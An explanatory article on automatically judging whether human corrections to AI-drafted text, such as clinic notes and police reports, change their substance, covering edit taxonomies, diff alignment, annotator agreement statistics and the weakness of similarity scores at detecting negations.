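# Judging automatically whether a human correction to AI output changed its substance

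## What counts as a change of substance

A materiality classifier is software that compares a text written by an AI system with the version a person edited, and judges which of the person's changes altered the substance. It is needed wherever people check AI-written text before they use it. For example, software drafts a clinic note from a recording of a visit, and the doctor usually edits the note before signing it. Lawyers do the same with contracts before sending them, and programmers with suggested functions before accepting them. Some of these changes only tidy the wording, while others reverse a fact, add a warning or change who a sentence applies to.

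The system receives a context, such as a recorded conversation or the surrounding code, and produces a draft. A person then turns the draft into a final version by editing it or approving it as it stands. An edit is one change between the two texts. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), a paper on training language models with such material, points out that developers get this data free for as long as the product is in use, because users edit text they need themselves. The usual way to learn what people prefer is to ask annotators which of two responses is better. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company has trained its models since 24 April 2026 on what individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, type and receive, unless they opt out; business and enterprise customers are exempt. Windows Central's *Microsoft's GitHub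 is going to start using Copilot interactions to train AI* (2026) quotes the list of collected data, which includes "Outputs accepted or modified by you".

Hospitals use the pairs differently, to find out where the drafts go wrong. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts and final versions from 200 clinic visits at the University of California, Irvine, as part of a quality improvement programme. Police forces in California must keep drafts as evidence under the state's law SB 524, which covers police reports that officers write with AI. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, the officer must sign that the facts are true, and the agency must keep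 the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the signed report, together with a record of who used the software and which footage went into it. A press release from the California State Senate gives transparency and accuracy as the aims. The law also lets vendors access the data to improve their systems' accuracy, so they can use material that an agency keeps for audit to improve the product.

Whatever the purpose, there are too many changes to read. The 200 visits alone yielded 1,804 word-level changes, which Guo and colleagues needed eight coders to sort. A defence lawyer comparing a police draft with the signed report wants to know whether the officer changed who drew a weapon, and doesn't need a list of corrected commas.

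### One discharge instruction

Suppose software drafts these instructions for a patient going home after minor surgery:

> Start aspirin tomorrow. Keep the dressing on for two weeks. Avoid all painkillers.

A clinician changes them to:

> Do not start aspirin tomorrow. Keep the dressing on for 2 wks. Avoid ibuprofen. Call the clinic if the wound bleeds through the dressing.

| Edit | Size | Effect on the patient | Label |
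|---|---|---|---|
| "Start" becomes "Do not start" | 2 words added | Leaves out a drug that makes bleeding more likely | Material (factual reversal) |
| "two weeks" becomes "2 wks" | 2 words replaced | None | Surface |
| "all painkillers" becomes "ibuprofen" | 1 word deleted, 1 replaced | May now take paracetamol | Material (scope change) |
| New sentence about bleeding | 10 words added | Knows when to call for help | Material (added warning) |

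Three of the four edits touch two words each. One of them changes nothing of substance, one allows the patient to treat the pain, and one stops the patient from taking a drug. A large edit can also leave the substance unchanged. If the page were longer and the clinician moved a forty-word paragraph from the top to the bottom, a word-by-word comparison could record forty deletions and forty insertions, but the patient would still do the same things. Clinicians often make edits like this. Guo and colleagues found them turning long paragraphs into bullet lists and moving a patient's surgical history under its own heading. A training method that penalizes the model more for larger edits, like the one in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, penalizes it for all of these changes.

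A material edit changes what a competent reader would believe or do, what a party is bound to, or how a program behaves. A surface edit changes wording, format or order but has none of these effects. There are several kinds of material edit, and real examples of most kinds are very short.

A factual reversal replaces a claim in the draft with its negation. *A Corpus-Based Study of Edit Categories in Featured and Non-Featured Wikipedia Articles* (Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2012) gives an example in which an editor changed "it is not a sacrament" to "it is a sacrament". Similarly, a correction reverses an instruction when it forbids what the draft told the reader to do. An added warning names a danger, or a way to deal with one, that the draft did not mention.

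A scope change widens or narrows the people, cases, times or conditions that a statement covers. In one sentence from *ArgRewrite V.2* (2022), a collection of revised argumentative essays, the writer added only the word "mainland". This takes some special administrative regions out of the claim, even though it looks like a choice of wording. A change of certainty keeps the statement but alters how firmly the author asserts it. For example, the clinicians at Irvine changed "due to" to "likely due to", and "no retinal or optic nerve disease" to "no obvious retinal or optic nerve disease".

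An omission removes something the reader would have relied on. One clinician in the same study deleted "EEG not done" (an EEG is a recording of the brain's electrical activity). Such a deletion leaves nothing false, but the next reader no longer learns from that line that nobody has done the test. These kinds of change overlap, and they do not cover everything. A clinician corrected "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", giving the dose of an epilepsy drug in milligrams. The edit was material but fit none of these kinds well.

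### The distinction before AI

Researchers who studied student writing drew a similar line decades ago. The best-known version is Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte's from 1981, which Guislain (1988) sets out in detail in *Revision*. Surface changes, in Faigley and Witte's words, "do not bring new information to a text or remove old information". They include paraphrases and formal changes, such as spelling, punctuation and abbreviation. Changes to what they called the text base add or delete content. These belong to the macrostructure if a summary of the text would have to change, and to the microstructure if it would not. Faigley and Witte used the scheme to compare six inexperienced student writers with six advanced students and six expert adults, and found that the inexperienced students made mostly surface changes.

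This scheme correctly classes "2 wks" as a formal surface change and "do not start" as a change to the text base. Most later schemes that separate meaning-preserving from meaning-changing edits descend from it or resemble it. But Faigley and Witte wanted to describe how people write, and their categories do not reflect the consequences of an edit. A tenfold error in one dose in a three-page discharge letter might not change a summary of the letter but still put the patient back in hospital. They also listed changes of modality with spelling as formal changes, although changing "may" to "shall" in a contract turns a permission into a duty.

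### Four questions about the same edit

Someone who asks whether an edit was "substantive" may want to know whether it changed the meaning, whether the change matters, whether the editor was right, or what the editor was trying to do. The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others.

An edit can change the meaning of a text without any practical consequence. Some of the Irvine clinicians added a sentence such as "It was a pleasure to see Ms. [NAME]", which is new content by any literal test, but no colleague will treat the patient differently because of it. Less often, an edit has consequences without changing the meaning of any sentence. For example, a clinician who moves the bleeding warning from the third page to the first line may well change what the patient does.

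An edit can change the substance of a text and still be wrong. If the clinician had the wrong patient's chart open, "do not start aspirin" is still a factual reversal, and a dangerous one. Daxenberger and Gurevych needed a separate category for vandalism in Wikipedia edits, such as changing "Einstein's key insight" to "Einstein's cheese master insight". In the clinical setting, Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the revisions were clinically correct. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of clinicians' edits as training data, warns against the assumption in earlier work that every clinician edit is fit to serve as the correct answer.

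Intention is a separate question, because an edit can have an effect the editor did not intend. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on why people revise, defines an edit intention as the editor's underlying goal in making a specific edit. The clinician who wrote "avoid ibuprofen" may have meant only to shorten the sentence, thinking of ibuprofen as the painkiller most people have at home, and narrowed the instruction by accident. Guo and colleagues had neither the recordings nor any statement from the clinicians, and say they cannot determine why anyone made a given edit. Labels in common use tend to combine intention with other judgments. The simplified scheme that Lan and colleagues present as typical has a category called verification, which includes "correcting factual errors". To apply it, a coder has to decide that the meaning changed,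 that the editor meant to fix a fact, and that the new version is true.

The questions also call for different evidence. Software that sees only the draft and the final version can make a fair attempt at judging whether the meaning changed. To judge whether the editor was right, it needs the facts, usually from the recording, chart or case file. Asking the editor may be the only way to learn what they intended. Whether the change matters depends on who will read the text and for what purpose.

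### Material to whom?

When a doctor changes "pneumonia" to "probable pneumonia" in a note, the edit affects the diagnosis code for an outpatient visit but not for an inpatient stay. Medical coders, the staff who translate notes into standard diagnosis codes, work in the United States from the CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026). Under the guidelines, coders record a diagnosis still marked "probable" at the end of an inpatient stay as if it were established. For an outpatient visit, they must not record a "probable" diagnosis and instead record whatever is certain, such as a symptom or an abnormal test result.

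So the same one-word edit is superficial to the coder in one setting and material in the other. The next doctor to treat the patient would probably consider it material in both, since a doubtful diagnosis may call for another test. Even "2 wks" is harmless only if the reader knows the abbreviation, which a nurse does but a patient with little English may not.

Researchers face the same choice when they design their categories. Guo and colleagues grouped changes of certainty with politeness under "Language and Style", but their discussion treats overconfident diagnostic wording as a clinical and possibly legal risk. These choices are consistent, because the category describes the kind of wording that changed and the discussion concerns what the change could lead to. But a hospital that used the top-level category to measure materiality would treat adding or removing "likely due to" like a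 change in politeness. Anyone who builds a materiality classifier has to decide first which reader a change must matter to, and for what decision.

### Scoring a classifier

A few standard measures describe how well a classifier reproduces people's labels for a set of edits. Suppose a reviewer labels 100 of 1,000 edits as material, and a classifier flags 150, including 80 of the reviewer's 100.

- The base rate is the share of all edits that are material: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
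- Precision is the share of flagged edits that are material: 80 of 150, or 53%.
- Recall is the share of material edits that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of surface edits that it leaves unflagged: 830 of 900, or 92%.

Accuracy is a poor guide because a program that called every edit "surface" would be right 90% of the time and catch no material edits. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only 10 edits in 1,000 were material, the same classifier, with the same recall and specificity, would catch 8 of them and raise about 77 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 53% to about 9%. Precision measured on one collection of documents is therefore a poor estimate of precision on another where material edits are rarer.

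The labels come from people who disagree, and raw agreement overstates their consistency. Suppose two reviewers label the same 100 edits, each calls 10 of them material, and they give the same label to 88. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible, which here gives (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would give. Krippendorff's alpha has the same scale and also handles more than two reviewers and missing labels. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, here 12% against 18.1%, which gives 1 − 0.12 / 0.181, or 0.34.

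Trained people do somewhat better than that on real edits. The eight coders at Irvine reached an average kappa of 0.568 after a training phase and two rounds of discussion. Three annotators working for Daxenberger and Gurevych reached an alpha of 0.67 on Wikipedia edits. The two groups sorted edits into 11 and 21 kinds, respectively, which is harder than choosing between material and surface. Still, at this level of agreement, anyone who scores a classifier against one person's labels will mark some answers wrong that a second person would have accepted.

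## Splitting a revision into edits and labelling each one

Before anyone can label an edit, they have to decide where it begins and ends. The software usually has only the two finished texts to work with. In their survey, Lan and colleagues describe how a program cuts both texts into segments, pairs each old segment with its counterpart in the new text, and finds the words that differ within each pair. Most projects then group those differences into larger units, which people or software label. A mistake at any of these steps changes the units to be labelled.

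### From two texts to a list of differences

The segments are usually sentences or paragraphs. Simple programs split text at punctuation marks, which wrongly splits sentences in clinical notes that contain abbreviations, such as "5 mg p.o. daily". Others use a trained model to predict the boundaries. The shorter a segment is, the more likely all its changes serve one purpose.

A program pairs old segments with new ones by scoring how similar they are, either by the words they share or by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, and then picking the best matches. Some programs pair paragraphs first to avoid comparing every sentence with every other. One segment can match several. In an example from Lan and colleagues, a Wikipedia paragraph about the Mariinsky Theatre has three sentences in the old version and four in the new one because an editor split the second.

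If an alignment program fails to pair "Start aspirin tomorrow" with "Do not start aspirin tomorrow", it outputs one deleted sentence and one new sentence. A classifier that labels them separately will record a dropped instruction and an added warning, and miss the factual reversal. Such failures can be common. *CASIMIR* (2024), a collection of revised scientific articles, used an alignment program called Bertalign, whose developers had reported 99% accuracy, but a manual check found that it was 89.7% accurate on these articles. The automatic labels for the purpose of each edit were right about 81% of the time. If the two kinds of error were independent, only about 72% of the edits would have both the right pairing and the right label.

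In *Re3* (Ruan, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2024), six master's students corrected by hand the pairs a program had proposed for 314 revised scientific papers. The proposals were 95% accurate. The students agreed perfectly on the corrected pairs, though starting from the same proposals probably made agreement easier.

Many programs find the differing words within a pair using an algorithm that Eugene Myers published in 1986. It looks for the fewest deletions and insertions that turn the old text into the new one. Guo and colleagues ran it on the words of the clinic notes from Irvine.

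Imagine a grid with the old words along the top and the new words down the side. A step to the right deletes an old word, and a step down inserts a new one. A diagonal step keeps a word that both texts have at that point, and costs nothing. The algorithm explores the routes with no paid steps, then those with one, then those with two, and each time follows the free diagonals as far as they go. It stops when a route reaches the bottom right corner. Here is the search for "start aspirin tomorrow" and "do not start aspirin tomorrow", ignoring capital letters:

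- With no paid steps, the search cannot move, because "start" and "do" differ.
- With one paid step, it can delete "start", which puts "aspirin" against "do", or insert "do", which puts "start" against "not". Neither pair matches.
- With two paid steps, it can insert "do" and "not". Now "start" meets "start", and three free steps lead to the corner.

The count is N + M − 2L, where N and M are the lengths of the two texts in words and L is the largest number of words they share in the same order. Here that is 3 + 5 − 6, or 2. If the program treats "Start" and "start" as different words, L falls to 2 and the count doubles to 4, even though the instruction is the same.

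Myers's algorithm has no substitution operation, so it records a changed word as one deletion and one insertion. Programs often merge the two into a replacement. The 1,804 word-level changes at Irvine were 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions.

### Where the comparison misleads

A route across the grid can only go right and down, so the words it keeps must be in the same order in both texts. If a clinician moves a sentence past a longer passage, the move therefore appears as a deletion and an insertion. This can inflate the edit count and hide a material edit. For example, if a clinician moves "Warfarin 5 mg daily" from the top of a long medication list to the bottom and changes the dose to 2.5 mg, the output shows one deleted line and one inserted line but doesn't mark the changed number. To detect the dose change, the program has to match deleted passages with similar inserted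 ones and compare each pair again.

Word-by-word comparison can miss paraphrases. In another example from Lan and colleagues, an author changed "went on to conduct" to "performed". The comparison treats the original phrase as a single deletion and does not connect "conduct" with "performed". Newer methods align spans by meaning, so they can match the two verbs and list the deletion of "went on to" separately. At Irvine, a clinician changed "she's doing okay" to "patient reports stable condition". The two phrases share no words, so comparing words alone cannot distinguish this edit from a new statement.

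One changed span can also contain two different edits. Clinicians at Irvine replaced the brand name "Lexapro" with "escitalopram", the generic name of the same antidepressant. If one of them had also doubled the dose, changing "Lexapro 10 mg" to "escitalopram 20 mg", the comparison would mark "Lexapro 10" as one replacement, although the new name is a surface edit and the new dose is a material one. Conversely, a clinician who corrects "he" to "she" in six places has made six replacements for one reason.

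### Edits grouped by purpose

*Actionable Feedback* therefore defines an atomic edit as the smallest change to the text that stems from "a single underlying clinician intent". All changes made for the same reason form one edit, so the six corrected pronouns would count as one. The antidepressant's new name and new dose would count as two, because the clinician changed them for different reasons.

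A language model splits each revision into edits. When it also labels them, it receives the draft, the final version and the patient's earlier notes. In the prompt's example, a clinician shortens "the patient had a fever and cough" to "the patient had a fever", which counts as one atomic edit, made to remove an unsupported symptom. The model must split a change if its parts differ in whether they alter clinical content, whether the earlier notes support them, or what the clinician intended. It copies out the old and new wording of each edit, which lets the researchers later undo one edit and keep the others.

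This definition fits the question of materiality much better than a list of changed words does, but it depends on the clinicians' reasons, which nobody recorded. The model has to infer those reasons before it can count the edits. If a clinician deletes three symptoms from a list, they may have removed three errors, or one error and two trivial details. The deletion counts as one edit in the first case and two in the second, even though the text is the same. Nurse practitioners checked a sample of the model's labels, but only for edits it had already extracted, so their verdicts do not show how often it missed an edit or split one wrongly.

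### The unit decides the numbers

Suppose a clinician shortens "patient" to "pt" nine times across six sentences of a note and, in one of those sentences, changes a dose from 10 to 20 mg. The share of material edits depends entirely on the unit:

| Unit | Edits | Material edits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level change | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Changed sentence | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Purpose | 2 | 1 | 50% |
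| Whole note | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Two hospitals with identical drafts and identical corrections could therefore publish figures of 10% and 50%. Because precision depends on the base rate, the scores of their classifiers would not be comparable either. (Counting a contract by section or by commitment has similar effects.)

Even the type of change depends on the unit. Ruan and colleagues point out that a phrase added to a sentence is an addition if the unit is the phrase and a modification if the unit is the sentence. The 314 papers they studied contain 11,648 sentence edits, which they also count as 5,064 paragraph edits or 2,008 section edits. On average, sentence edits equalled 18.45% of the number of sentences in the original paper, and those that changed facts, evidence or claims equalled 11.18%. The most heavily edited papers often did not have a high share of such changes, which suggests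 that their authors were mainly fixing the language.

In *Identifying Semantic Edit Intentions from Revisions in Wikipedia* (2017), Yang, Halfaker and colleagues labelled whole revisions, meaning everything an editor saved at once, instead of individual edits. They reasoned that a single edit can hide what the editor was doing. When someone reorganizes an article, for example, they move many passages, and each move looks like an unrelated deletion or addition if a coder sees nothing else. Coders who label atomic edits therefore also need to see the whole revision.

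### How labelling schemes descend from one another

Many later schemes build on Faigley and Witte's division between surface changes and changes to the text base. *UNIT* (Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut, 2025) traces 24 schemes with 232 categories in total. Daxenberger and Gurevych kept the division in their scheme for Wikipedia and added the objects edited there, such as files and templates. Fan Zhang and Diane Litman kept it in 2015 for student essays, but split content changes by the part of the argument they affect, such as a claim or the reasoning behind it. A year later they merged all surface changes into one category because they were interested in the arguments. *ArgRewrite V.2* uses a related scheme to label its essays.

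Yang and colleagues drew on all three earlier schemes and refined the result with Wikipedia editors. Of their 13 intentions, eight could apply to any text, such as elaboration and simplification, and five are specific to Wikipedia, such as removing vandalism. Later projects regrouped or merged these 13.

Another line of work draws on guides to clear writing. *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (Du, Raheja and colleagues, 2022) builds on this work to classify the edits in IteraTeR, a collection of revised Wikipedia articles, news reports and abstracts of scientific papers. The paper divides edits that preserve the meaning into fluency, coherence, clarity and style, but puts almost everything that changes the meaning into a single category. That suits its aim of improving writing, but finding material edits requires fine distinctions among changes of meaning and hardly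 any among changes of style. Ruan and colleagues' scheme for full papers is somewhat closer to this because it separates changes to facts or evidence from changes to claims.

Similar labels from different schemes are not interchangeable. "Copy editing" in Yang and colleagues' scheme overlaps with four categories in other schemes, which range from punctuation to changes in point of view. Their "clarification" means explaining an existing fact, while "clarity" in IteraTeR means making the text more readable. Only 58.6% of the 232 categories came with both a definition and an example. A developer who combines training data from several collections by matching category names will therefore mix different kinds of edits under one label.

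*UNIT* combines the 24 schemes into one, with clearer definitions and more examples. Three volunteers used it to label sentences and paragraphs from two collections, and Lan and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. Agreement was 0.40 on IteraTeR's data, against 0.37 with IteraTeR's own scheme, and 0.41 on a collection of scientific papers, against 0.29 with the scheme from *Re3*. So better definitions help, but people still disagree a lot. The test included no legal documents or software documentation.

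### One label or several

A labelling scheme can be a flat list of categories or a hierarchy, which usually separates edits that change the meaning from those that do not, then divides each group further. A hierarchy is useful when people disagree only about the details. In IteraTeR, 312 of the 393 edits with the final label "coherence" lacked a unanimous vote. In about 81% of the disagreements, the competing label was clarity or fluency, which, like coherence, are categories of edits that preserve the meaning. These disputes don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the meaning changed, but a flat scheme counts them as errors like any other.

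Du and colleagues give each edit exactly one label. That works if each edit has one purpose, but if an edit changes both the name and the dose in "escitalopram 20 mg", a single label records only one of them. Multi-label schemes record both. Yang and colleagues allowed several intentions per revision, and Guo and colleagues allowed several codes per unit. However, the percentages of edits with each label then no longer add up to 100%, so they don't show how many edits were material.

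### Why intention is not materiality

These schemes label what an editor wanted to achieve or what kind of content changed, but not how much the change matters. Yang and colleagues note that an added sentence can be clarification, elaboration or vandalism, so the intention cannot be inferred from the form of the edit. Edits with the same intention can also differ in effect. Their category "simplification" includes edits that remove information, so it could apply both to cutting a redundant clause from a leaflet and to cutting "unless you are pregnant".

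Categories for meaning-preserving edits also contain edits that change the meaning. In the opening example of Du and colleagues' paper, an author had written that a method "has been applied" for Brazilian Portuguese and changed this to "is currently customized". The edit is labelled coherence, although the new wording suggests that the method would need adapting for another language. Guo and colleagues give "pain" becoming "myalgia" as an example of replacing a lay term with jargon "while preserving the underlying meaning". But myalgia is muscle pain, so the new word excludes joint pain.

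An edit's importance can be a separate label. In *An Empirical Analysis of Edit Importance between Document Versions*, Goyal et al. (2017) studied how important people consider individual edits and fitted a regression model to predict this from linguistic features. Its predictions correlated highly with the judgments of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. A materiality classifier would need ratings from the readers whom the change affects, or from people who can judge on their behalf.

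### What the clinicians at Irvine changed

Guo and colleagues' study is the most detailed of these for text that an AI system drafted. The 200 notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, who used two commercial products between September 2024 and August 2025. The researchers compared 314 sections of these notes with their drafts. They then grouped the word-level changes into 713 edit units, each consisting of the smallest run of sentences that contained a change and any changes adjacent to it. Coders could give a unit any of 11 codes:

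| Code | Units | Share | Example or content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 285 | 40.0% | Type, timing or status of a test |
| Symptoms | 216 | 30.3% | "Cramping" becomes "Cramping at night" |
| Medication | 195 | 27.3% | Name, dose, route or frequency |
| Diagnosis | 185 | 25.9% | "epilepsy" becomes "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Past medical history | 135 | 18.9% | Earlier visit to a kidney specialist added |
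| Social context | 127 | 17.8% | "lives with spouse" added |
| Demographics and identity | 63 | 8.8% | Misspelled name corrected |
| Lay term or jargon | 51 | 7.2% | "pain" becomes "myalgia" |
| Abbreviation | 32 | 4.5% | "right arm" becomes "R arm" |
| Certainty | 29 | 4.1% | "due to" becomes "likely due to" |
| Empathy and politeness | 22 | 3.1% | Courtesy sentence added |

The coders assigned 1,340 codes, an average of 1.9 per unit. Most of the codes concern clinical content, and many of the edits they describe were clearly material. One clinician changed a hospitalization to an emergency department visit. Another replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a disease of the muscles and skin, with a suspected drug reaction, in line with a negative blood test recorded in the note.

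The table still doesn't show that most edits were material. The codes identify the subject of an edit, so a trivial rewording of a symptom may count the same as removing a symptom the patient never had. None of the 11 codes covers moving or reformatting text, although the researchers found this often enough to make it one of their five main themes. When a clinician moved a surgical history under its own heading, the comparison would have produced deletions and insertions full of clinical terms, some of which may have received clinical codes.

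The sample also contains only notes that clinicians had edited, so it cannot show how often they signed a draft unchanged. The two products differed on some codes. Medication, for example, appeared in 32.2% of the units for one product and 22.1% for the other. But the first product had 39 notes from family medicine and one from orthopaedic surgery, while the second had 15 from family medicine and 14 from orthopaedic surgery. This difference in specialties alone might explain the gap, and the researchers did not design the study to compare the products.

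### Scoring a classifier against disputed labels

Seven of the eight coders were PhD students and one was an MD-PhD student, all with experience in health informatics research. To get the kappa of 0.568, Guo and colleagues calculated kappa for each code and each of the 28 pairs of coders, then averaged over the codes and then over the pairs. They do not report a separate value for each code.

Suppose every code had the average kappa of 0.568. Coders marked tests and orders in 40% of the units, so two coders would agree on that code in 79% of units. If all coders make mistakes independently and equally often, each is right about 88% of the time. A perfect classifier scored against one coder would then appear wrong on 12% of units, and its kappa would be about 0.75. A classifier as good as a coder would score 0.568. A developer who sees a kappa of 0.6 therefore can't assume that the classifier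 could improve all the way to 1.

Rare codes are harder to apply consistently. Coders marked a change of certainty in 4.1% of the units. Two coders would agree on 97% of units, but mostly because both left them unmarked. Where one coder marked a change of certainty, the other would too only 59% of the time. A classifier as good as a trained coder would therefore have 59% precision and recall on edits such as "likely due to", which a hospital may particularly want to catch.

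Agreement probably varies by label, as it did for Yang and colleagues, whose four annotators reached a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89 on vandalism but only 0.39 on clarification. Alpha measures how consistent the annotators are as a group and rises with the number of annotators, so these figures look better than a kappa would. The overall alpha of 0.78 corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.47 between two annotators, and the 0.39 for clarification to roughly 0.14.

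Agreement also depends on who does the labelling and how they trained. Ruan and colleagues' annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 with the *Re3* scheme after 15 hours of training, further discussion and repeated quality checks. The volunteers in the *UNIT* study used the same scheme on other papers and reached a kappa of only 0.29, down from 0.51 in their second practice round. Their agreement fell between practice and the real task with every scheme they used, so high agreement in training is weak evidence that later labels will be reliable.

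Adjudication means settling disputed labels by discussion, a vote or an expert's decision. It is good at removing careless mistakes. If three coders are each right 88% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 96% of the time. The rise in agreement that often accompanies adjudication is less informative. Kappa for IteraTeR rose from 0.36 to 0.50 after linguists relabelled the edits on which the crowd workers had reached no majority. With three labels per edit, these were the edits on which all three workers had disagreed, so new labels could only raise the raw agreement or leave it unchanged.

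Adjudication cannot provide information that none of the coders had. The coders at Irvine had no recordings, so they could all agree that a dose had changed without knowing which dose was correct. If all the coders misread a specialist's abbreviation the same way, voting won't correct the mistake. Voting also cannot resolve a real ambiguity. When a clinician writes that there is "no confirmed diagnosis of AFib" (atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat), the edit concerns both the diagnosis and its certainty. If the scheme allows only one label, the majority picks one, and the finished data doesn't record that the other was equally defensible.

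The voting rule also affects the labels. Yang and colleagues accepted an intention only if at least three of the four annotators had chosen it. If a hospital applied this rule to materiality, and two of four nurses thought an edit could harm the patient, the edit would be labelled harmless. A classifier that flagged it would be scored as raising a false alarm. Du and colleagues published each annotator's label along with the majority's, as did Ruan and colleagues, so anyone who scores a classifier on their data can look at the disputed edits separately.

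## Similarity scores and entailment tests

The simplest materiality classifiers don't need training on labelled edits. A program computes a score comparing the draft with the final version and classifies the edit as material if the score crosses a fixed threshold. This is fast enough for a hospital to run on every note, but it works only if material edits score differently from surface edits.

### Three similarity scores

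The simplest score is the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text:

> normalised edit distance = d(A, B) / max(|A|, |B|)

Here d(A, B) is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn text A into text B, and |A| and |B| are the lengths of the texts. A program can count everything in words or everything in characters. Identical texts score 0, and texts with nothing in common score 1.

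*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) pairs the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people rated almost equivalent, at 0.96 out of 1. A third sentence negates the original. If it only adds "not", that single insertion gives a normalised distance of 1/8, or 0.125. The paraphrase takes two substitutions and an insertion, so its distance is 3/8, or 0.375. Any threshold that flags the negation therefore flags the paraphrase too. In a longer sentence the negation would be harder to detect, since one extra word in 26 gives a distance of only 0.04. By contrast, the Irvine clinician's change from "she's doing okay" to "patient reports stable condition" has a distance of 1, the maximum.

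Embeddings are supposed to solve this problem. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Programs usually compare two embeddings, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

> cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The length ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in u. The cosine is 1 if the two lists are proportional, and it falls as their proportions differ more.

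Eight of the nine embedding models in Cao's example gave the negation a higher cosine similarity than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95. One of the eight, bge-base-en-v1.5, gave the negation 0.96 and the paraphrase 0.88. A threshold set for one model also does not work for others, because one model gave the negation 0.94 and another gave the paraphrase the same score.

A toy embedding with three numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number records the topic, the second whether the text affirms or denies the claim, and the third the style. The draft is (10, 1, 0). A reversal changes only the sign of the second number, giving (10, −1, 0), and its cosine with the draft is 99/101, or 0.98. A paraphrase that changes only the style, to (10, 1, 3), gets 0.96. The embedding records the reversal, but in a number too small to affect the cosine much. (The numbers in real embeddings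 don't have such clear roles.)

BERTScore compares two texts word by word. A language model computes an embedding for each word in its context, and the program finds the most similar word in the other text. It averages the similarities of these matches for each text, then combines the two averages. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), BERTScore agrees with human judgments better than older scores based on shared words, particularly for paraphrases. But if an editor inserts "not", every word of the draft still has a near-perfect match in the final version, so the score hardly falls.

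*MedMeta* (2026) found the same weakness in longer medical texts. Language models wrote conclusions for meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, from either the correct evidence or a negated version of it. Average BERTScores against the published conclusions were 0.835 to 0.855 for texts written from the correct evidence and 0.840 to 0.845 for those written from the negated evidence.

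### Which changes of meaning go unnoticed

Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, generated about 13,000 test cases like Cao's. Their program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one element, and turns the graph back into a sentence. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake". Two people checked 200 of the results and found that almost all had a different meaning from the original. The researchers then counted how often 29 embedding models scored the altered sentence at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase:

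| Change | Altered sentence at least as close |
|---|---|
| Word replaced by its opposite | 31.0% |
| Negation added | 29.2% |
| Roles swapped | 20.8% |
| Detail removed | 10.3% |
| Word replaced by a more general one | 8.7% |

The low figure for removed details may not apply to ordinary omissions, because Li and colleagues kept only sentences that another model had confidently classed as contradicting the original. Deleting a detail such as "EEG not done" from a note does not contradict the original. The best model scored 0.95 out of 1 when the paraphrases reused most of the original words, but 0.80 when they were worded more freely.

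Embedding models are particularly weak with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This task is harder than noticing that a number has changed, because it requires comparing sizes. But other evidence also suggests that changing a fact has little effect on cosine similarity. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) changed only the key fact in 1,000 correct answers, and the average cosine similarity between the two versions was still 0.91.

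For whole documents, embeddings may do no better than edit distance. In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) made surface changes, such as typos, and changes of meaning, such as negations, to academic papers, legislation and news articles. A score passed on a document if it ranked the surface changes closest to the original, then a summary, then the changes of meaning. Random rankings would pass one time in six. A version of normalised edit distance passed 33% of the time, the best embedding model 32%, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small 1%. The test is hard because a long document with one negated sentence has far more in common with the original than a summary does. A materiality classifier doesn't need to rank summaries, so the scores may be better at sorting edits than they were at this test.

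### The audit of cosine thresholds

Developers already build cosine similarity thresholds into products, and Frias (2026) audited several in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. One was a "drift guard" in a system of AI agents, which compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below 0.60. Another, from the LlamaIndex toolkit, accepts an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer reaches 0.8.

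People usually reverse an instruction by adding or swapping a word or two, but when they restate it in full, they replace most of the words. Frias measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Typical reversals scored about 0.72 against the original, and full restatements about 0.06. Because the two groups differ in both meaning and wording, a test that compares them can't show which of the two a score responds to.

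Frias therefore used four variants of each original, so that wording and meaning varied independently. For the instruction "Keep the dressing on overnight", they could be:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | Leave the dressing on overnight | Don't remove that bandage before morning |
| Opposite instruction | Keep the dressing off overnight | That bandage should come off at bedtime |

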